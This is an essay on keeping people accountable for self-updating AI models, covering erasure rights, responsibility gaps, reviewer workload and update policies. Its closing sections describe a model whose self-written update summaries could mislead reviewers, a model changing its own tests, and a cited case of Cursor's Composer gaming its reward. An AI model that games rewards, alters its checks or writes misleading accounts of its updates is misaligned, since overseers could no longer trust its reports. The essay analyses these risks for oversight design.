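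The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend legal claims. The legal obligation exception probably doesn't justify storing every application for ten years, because the AI Act requires documentation of the training data, not a complete copy. An order from the AI Office to retain specific data would be a much stronger basis. The exception for legal claims could cover the records behind a disputed ranking, but it would be hard to justify keeping everyone's data just because someone might sue.

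Erasure can also break tools that depend on the log. If the vendor deletes one applicant's text, it can no longer replay the original training exactly or compute that applicant's influence on the model. A hash chain can remain valid if it contains only fingerprints and the vendor stores the text elsewhere. But a fingerprint may be personal data if someone can link it to the applicant, for example by guessing the original text. The vendor can make such guessing impractical by mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint and deleting that value along with the text.

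The weights may also retain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge case by case whether someone could extract the data from it. Deleting an application from the log therefore may not be enough if the model can still reveal parts of that application.

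Restoring an old checkpoint can undo an erasure. Suppose an applicant asks for erasure in March, and the vendor deletes her application and retrains the current model without it. In April, an update goes wrong and the vendor restores February's version, which still contains her application's influence. To prevent this, the vendor needs to keep a list of erasures, with just enough information to identify the affected versions, and check it before every rollback. It can then repeat the deletion before putting the restored model back into use.

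## Arguments over whether update records keep people accountable

A company can keep every record the law requires and still have nobody answerable for its model. Whether update records prevent this depends on what accountability consists of and when it is fair to blame a person for what a machine did.

### Which parts of accountability a record can supply

Researchers who study record-keeping for AI often start from a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor, who owes an explanation and may face consequences, and a forum, which can question and judge the actor. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition fits companies too.

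Suppose the customer who never got the promised refund takes the retailer to court. The update log helps with some parts of the relationship and not with others:

| Part of the definition | What the log contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The name of whoever approved Wednesday's update | A decision on whether that person, a manager or the company should answer for it |
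| Forum | Nothing | A court or other body that can demand an answer |
| Explanation and justification | The training notes, the test results and the stated reason for approval | A person who can say why approving the update was reasonable |
| Questions | Evidence for checking the answers | The right to ask |
| Judgment | Facts about what happened | A standard of acceptable conduct |
| Consequences | Nothing | The power to order compensation, dismiss someone or damage a reputation |

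Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. Transparency alone isn't accountability, since a company can publish extensively without any particular forum examining what it publishes. Ojewale and colleagues likewise treat records as support for questioning and consequences.

A log can contain a reason for an update, but someone else has to decide whether the reason was good enough. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, makes this point about technical standards, one of which defines traceability partly as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The traced record doesn't show whether that reason justifies the element. In the retailer's log, "refund page changed" would explain why the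 model trained on Wednesday, but it wouldn't show whether it was acceptable to release the updated model without a test on refunds.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. The argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
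2. If a machine changes its own rules while in use, its manufacturer and operator can't sufficiently predict or control what it does.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does as a result.

Matthias gives the example of an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. Testing helps less than usual, because the elevator keeps changing after the test. It also learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concludes that morality and law need a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

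An update log weakens the second premise, but mostly after the fact. On Wednesday, nobody at the retailer knew that the model had misread the refund policy. By Saturday evening, staff had found the error in the log. They could still say they didn't foresee the first false promise, but they would have no such excuse if they left the faulty version running until Monday. Saved versions also give the retailer a kind of control missing from another of Matthias's examples, in which a Mars vehicle learns to judge terrain and then falls into a hole.

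The most direct reply to Matthias is that people remain responsible for choosing to use a learning system. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a military mission, where it unlawfully kills civilians. A commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for that decision without having foreseen the particular deaths. Matthias anticipates part of this reply when he says that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he regards that as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait.

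How separate the two are depends on what people knew about the risk. Suppose tests show that 1% of the retailer's updates introduce a false policy. With an update every weekday, a manager who turns on self-updating can expect two or three such errors a year. She couldn't know that one would come on this Wednesday or concern refunds, but she accepted the errors on her customers' behalf. It seems fair to expect her to have a way of catching them and compensating people. Deploying the system without measuring the error rate would hardly be a better excuse.

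Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that the reply works less well for engineers who built the system but had little say in its release. It also doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Other philosophers accept the gap but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. On this view, society can accept some harm without blame if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that leaving the question to engineers would let them judge themselves by their own standard.

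### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that "the" responsibility gap is at least four problems:

- **Culpability:** a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own actions to one another, because they don't understand the system they used. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
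- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency, for example because the decisions now depend on a private contractor's software.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or run a system don't recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfill it.

An update log helps most with the two kinds of accountability, because it gives people material for an explanation. Liability rules can get victims compensated without closing any of the other gaps. Active responsibility is the hardest to improve with records, and logging might even weaken it if staff come to see completing the log as their whole duty.

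Some evidence suggests that records change the work they describe. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that organizations rearrange their activities to make them recordable, and that employees then adapt to the recording system or try to evade it. They surveyed 100 practitioners and found signs of employees resisting such practices. The survey covered algorithmic systems in general, so it doesn't show how people would behave when approving self-applied updates. But reviewers would probably approve updates faster if an operator measured them by the number of approvals they logged.

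### How many people it takes to read the updates

Some proposals for keeping people answerable assume that someone can review what the model learns. Consider the operator with 200 updates a day, and suppose each update contains 1,000 examples that the model wrote. Reading one example and deciding whether it is acceptable takes 30 seconds. The daily work is

$$200 \times 1{,}000 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 6{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ hours}$$

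This requires about 208 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day, assuming they take no breaks and never discuss difficult cases. If the updates continue through the weekend and reviewers work five days a week, the operator needs 292.

Matthias foresaw this difficulty. He wrote that supervision by a human expert can be impossible in principle, when the machine has information that the expert lacks, or simply too expensive. He added that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This last claim is too strong for the retailer, because checking what a model learns can take much less time than doing its work. Reading 300 notes at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, while the model may answer thousands of customers a day.

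If reviewers read a random sample of 30 examples from each of the 200 updates, the work falls to about six full-time jobs. But if 20 of the 1,000 examples in an update are faulty, the sample misses all of them 54% of the time.

### A named authorizer for every update

The least demanding position is that update records keep people accountable as long as every update can be traced to a person who authorized it. One good reason for this view is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what to a large organization's decision. Committee members leave before their ideas take effect, and the outcome may combine "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Requiring a named approver gives a court someone to summon, and it may also improve the decision, because people who expect criticism tend to adjust their conduct in advance. Software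 can easily enforce the rule by blocking any version without an approval from being served.

Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, presents traceability as a way to put accountability into practice, but he asks for much more than a recorded name. He wants traceability to establish how a system worked, how it was built and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. The records must also connect to people's understanding of the system and of the decisions behind it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) summarizes the proposal as including reproducibility and a transparent design process among its conditions, and structured logs among its tools. Kroll finds gaps between what traceability requires and the tools available to practitioners.

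*The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, which counts against the claim that a neural network is too mysterious to explain. That may be true of an update given enough time and the right experiments, such as retraining the model without a suspicious group of notes. But the person approving the update may still not understand it.

With 200 updates a day, a single authorizer who works eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read four of its 1,000 examples. The log will accurately record 200 approvals, each with her name, the time and a reason. If one of those updates harms someone, the forum can question her, but she can't say what the update taught the model or why it was reasonable to approve it.

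Blaming her for the harm would be unfair by Matthias's first premise, because she had neither the knowledge nor much control. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed despite having little control over an automated system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to avoid both this kind of scapegoating and its opposite, impunity for everyone. They discuss an Uber car in automated mode that ran over a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. By their account, the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control centered on the operator in the car.

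A forum doesn't have to stop at the name in the log. Bovens distinguishes four strategies:

- **Corporate:** hold the organization itself to account.
- **Hierarchical:** start with the person at the top, who can then question subordinates.
- **Collective:** hold any member responsible for the conduct of the whole.
- **Individual:** judge each person by what he or she actually contributed.

He considers the individual strategy morally better than the hierarchical and collective ones for assigning blame and punishment. Applied here, it shifts blame from the authorizer to the executive who decided on 200 updates a day with one person to approve them. A forum can hold the executive accountable only if that decision is recorded, so the log should include who set the pace of updating and the number of reviewers.

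The rule works much better at the retailer's scale. One authorizer has time to read all of Wednesday's notes alongside the refund page, so it would be reasonable to expect her to spot the misreading and explain herself if she didn't.

### Understanding, time and the power to stop an update

On a more demanding view, records are necessary, but somebody must also understand them, review them in time and have the power to stop the system. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that accountability requires a view of the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. They draw on Ananny and Crawford, two critics of transparency as an ideal, who argue that seeing inside one component does not replace "understanding how it works as a system". The training notes are one component of a self-updating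 model, so to explain why false promises increased, an investigator may also need the filter that selected the notes, the customers' reactions and the staff's reasons for choosing that filter.

More information can also make review harder. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people working with swarms of autonomous machines in emergencies, warns that raw transparency can overwhelm its audience. It also describes a "transparency fallacy", in which an explanation does little good because nobody reviews it or can correct the result. A log that grows by 200,000 examples a day could easily have both problems.

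Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include a similar requirement in their account of meaningful human control. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use must know enough about what the system can and can't do, understand that they may have to answer for the action, and be able to fulfill that role. The authorizer with 2.4 minutes per update fails this test even though her name is on every approval.

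The requirement to review updates in time is hard to meet when updates are frequent. One person needs 500 minutes to read 1,000 examples, and the operator makes an update every 7.2 minutes. By the time she finishes, the operator has made 69 more, each building on the one before. If she rejects the one she reviewed, the operator has to discard those 69 or repeat their training without it. Review therefore has to come before an update takes effect, which limits how often the model can change. With ten reviewers, the operator could make nine reviewed updates a day.

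Reviewers can read an update's training text and still not understand its effects, because the text can pass on traits that no reviewer could see in it, as in the subliminal learning experiments. They also need tests of the updated model and the authority to demand more when a result looks odd.

Bovens's definition suggests a correction to this position, because it treats accountability as coming after the fact and distinguishes it from control, a broader idea that includes orders given in advance. A court can hold a bus company to account without being able to stop a bus. Similarly, the forum can judge the people who run a self-updating model without having the power to halt it. The company's own reviewers do need that power, because it would be unfair to blame them for an outcome they couldn't control. An operator may meet one of these requirements but not the other, for example by giving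 its staff a working stop button while refusing to answer anyone outside the company.

### Fixed weights and approved releases

Under the strictest position, the core weights of consequential systems would stay fixed or change only in releases that people have approved. The best argument for this draws on Matthias, who attributes much of the responsibility gap to machines that no longer have separate phases for training and use. If those phases are separated again, a test report describes the model people are using, and an investigator has a few versions to examine instead of thousands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also say that learning systems that can reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control, since the changes may not reliably follow the reasons of designers, regulators or users.

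Suppose the operator lets the model make its 200 updates a day in a working copy and releases one version a week. Each release then contains 1,400 updates and 1.4 million examples. Reading the examples would still take 292 people a full working week, so the training text is no easier to review, but the resulting model is easier to test. Five testers can spend their combined 200 hours a week on the one version that customers will use, instead of less than nine minutes on each of 1,400 versions.

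Weekly releases slow learning. Matthias imagines a week-long conference on the 34th floor of the office tower. The elevators should learn to wait there during the conference, but a weekly release might arrive as the guests are leaving. If the retailer's model learned a wrong returns address, it would repeat that address until the next release, unless staff could put the correction in a document that the model uses.

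Documents and memory are useful for correcting a model, but they can also change its behavior while its weights stay fixed, as Tallam's experiment with stored memories showed. An operator that freezes the weights therefore still has to log changes to memory.

The leading commercial language models still had frozen weights at the start of 2026, and hundreds of millions of people used them. This suggests that, so far, society can do without machines that learn in use, though Matthias believed it can't. Approved releases therefore seem the better default for a system that ranks job applicants or recommends insulin doses. An operator that wants to update such a system continuously should have to show what users would gain from faster updates.

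### Approving a policy instead of each update

As a compromise between reading every example and freezing the weights, an operator can approve a policy in advance and let the model make any update that complies with it. The EU's exception for planned changes and the FDA's change control plans already allow something like this. One person can read and understand a policy of a few pages, but not 200,000 examples a day.

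A vague policy could have allowed Wednesday's faulty update. A useful policy specifies the permitted subjects, who or what writes the training text, the tests every update must pass, and how far the model may move from the last version people tested. It also names someone who can stop the updates and sets an expiry date for the approval. The model must not be able to change the tests, because it could then loosen the policy without anyone's approval.

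Whoever approves such a policy should also know how often harmful updates will get through. Suppose 2% of the 200 daily updates are harmful and the tests catch 95% of them. Then four updates a day are harmful, and one reaches customers every five days, or 73 a year. Matthias would object that a statistic doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He makes this point about the claim that 97% of elevators perform close to their best.

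A forum can use the statistic to judge whether it was reasonable to accept 73 harmful updates a year, though not to determine who is to blame for a particular one. Accepting them may well be reasonable if each one gives a few customers the wrong opening hours, but it clearly isn't if each one could lead to a wrong insulin dose. The person who approved the policy knew the rate and could have insisted on stricter tests or fewer updates, so it is fair to ask her to justify her decision. As with Simpson and Müller's threshold for acceptable risk, the operator's engineers shouldn't set the rate alone, because other people bear the harm.

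Somebody then has to check the estimated rate. Two reviewers could between them read about two randomly chosen updates a day in full. If 10% of all updates contained the same kind of error, the reviewers would have an 88% chance of finding an example within ten days ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). They would miss most bad updates, but they would soon learn that the policy was failing.

Approving an update policy can replace approving each update when errors are easy to correct and the operator has measured how often they occur. It is a poor substitute when a single update could cause serious or irreversible harm, because the harm would happen before anyone could detect a problem from the error rate.

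### When the model writes the summaries

An operator could also keep approving updates individually and have the model summarize each one. At one minute per summary, one person could review 200 updates in three hours and 20 minutes.

A model with a false belief may repeat it in the summary. The retailer's model had misread the refund page, so it might describe Wednesday's notes as "refund answers brought into line with company policy". The reviewer couldn't distinguish this from a correct update by reading the summary alone. Suppose four of the 200 updates are harmful each day. If the summaries come from an independent source that overlooks 5% of the problems, the reviewer misses one harmful update every five days. If they come from the same model and repeat its mistake 80% of the time, she misses about three a day, and the log still shows that every update was carefully reviewed.

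People also write accounts of their own conduct, as the actor is supposed to do in Bovens's definition. But the forum can question a manager about her report, and she may lose her job if it is false. A model faces no comparable consequence, so the forum needs another reason to trust its summary. Questioning the model may not provide one, since its answers come from the same weights as the summary.

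The operator can make the summaries more reliable by having a frozen model from a different family write them, although the two models may still miss some of the same things. Ordinary software can add facts that don't depend on any model's judgment, such as how many notes mention refunds and which test answers changed. Staff can compare a random sample of summaries with the full training text. The log should name the model version that wrote each summary, so that an investigator who finds a misleading one can check others from the same version.

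The operator should also keep the reviewer's decisions out of the model's rewards. Cursor's Composer learned to raise its reward without becoming more useful. If a model earned a reward whenever a person approved its update, training could likewise favor summaries that win approval over accurate ones. The approval rate would then rise even if the updates got worse.
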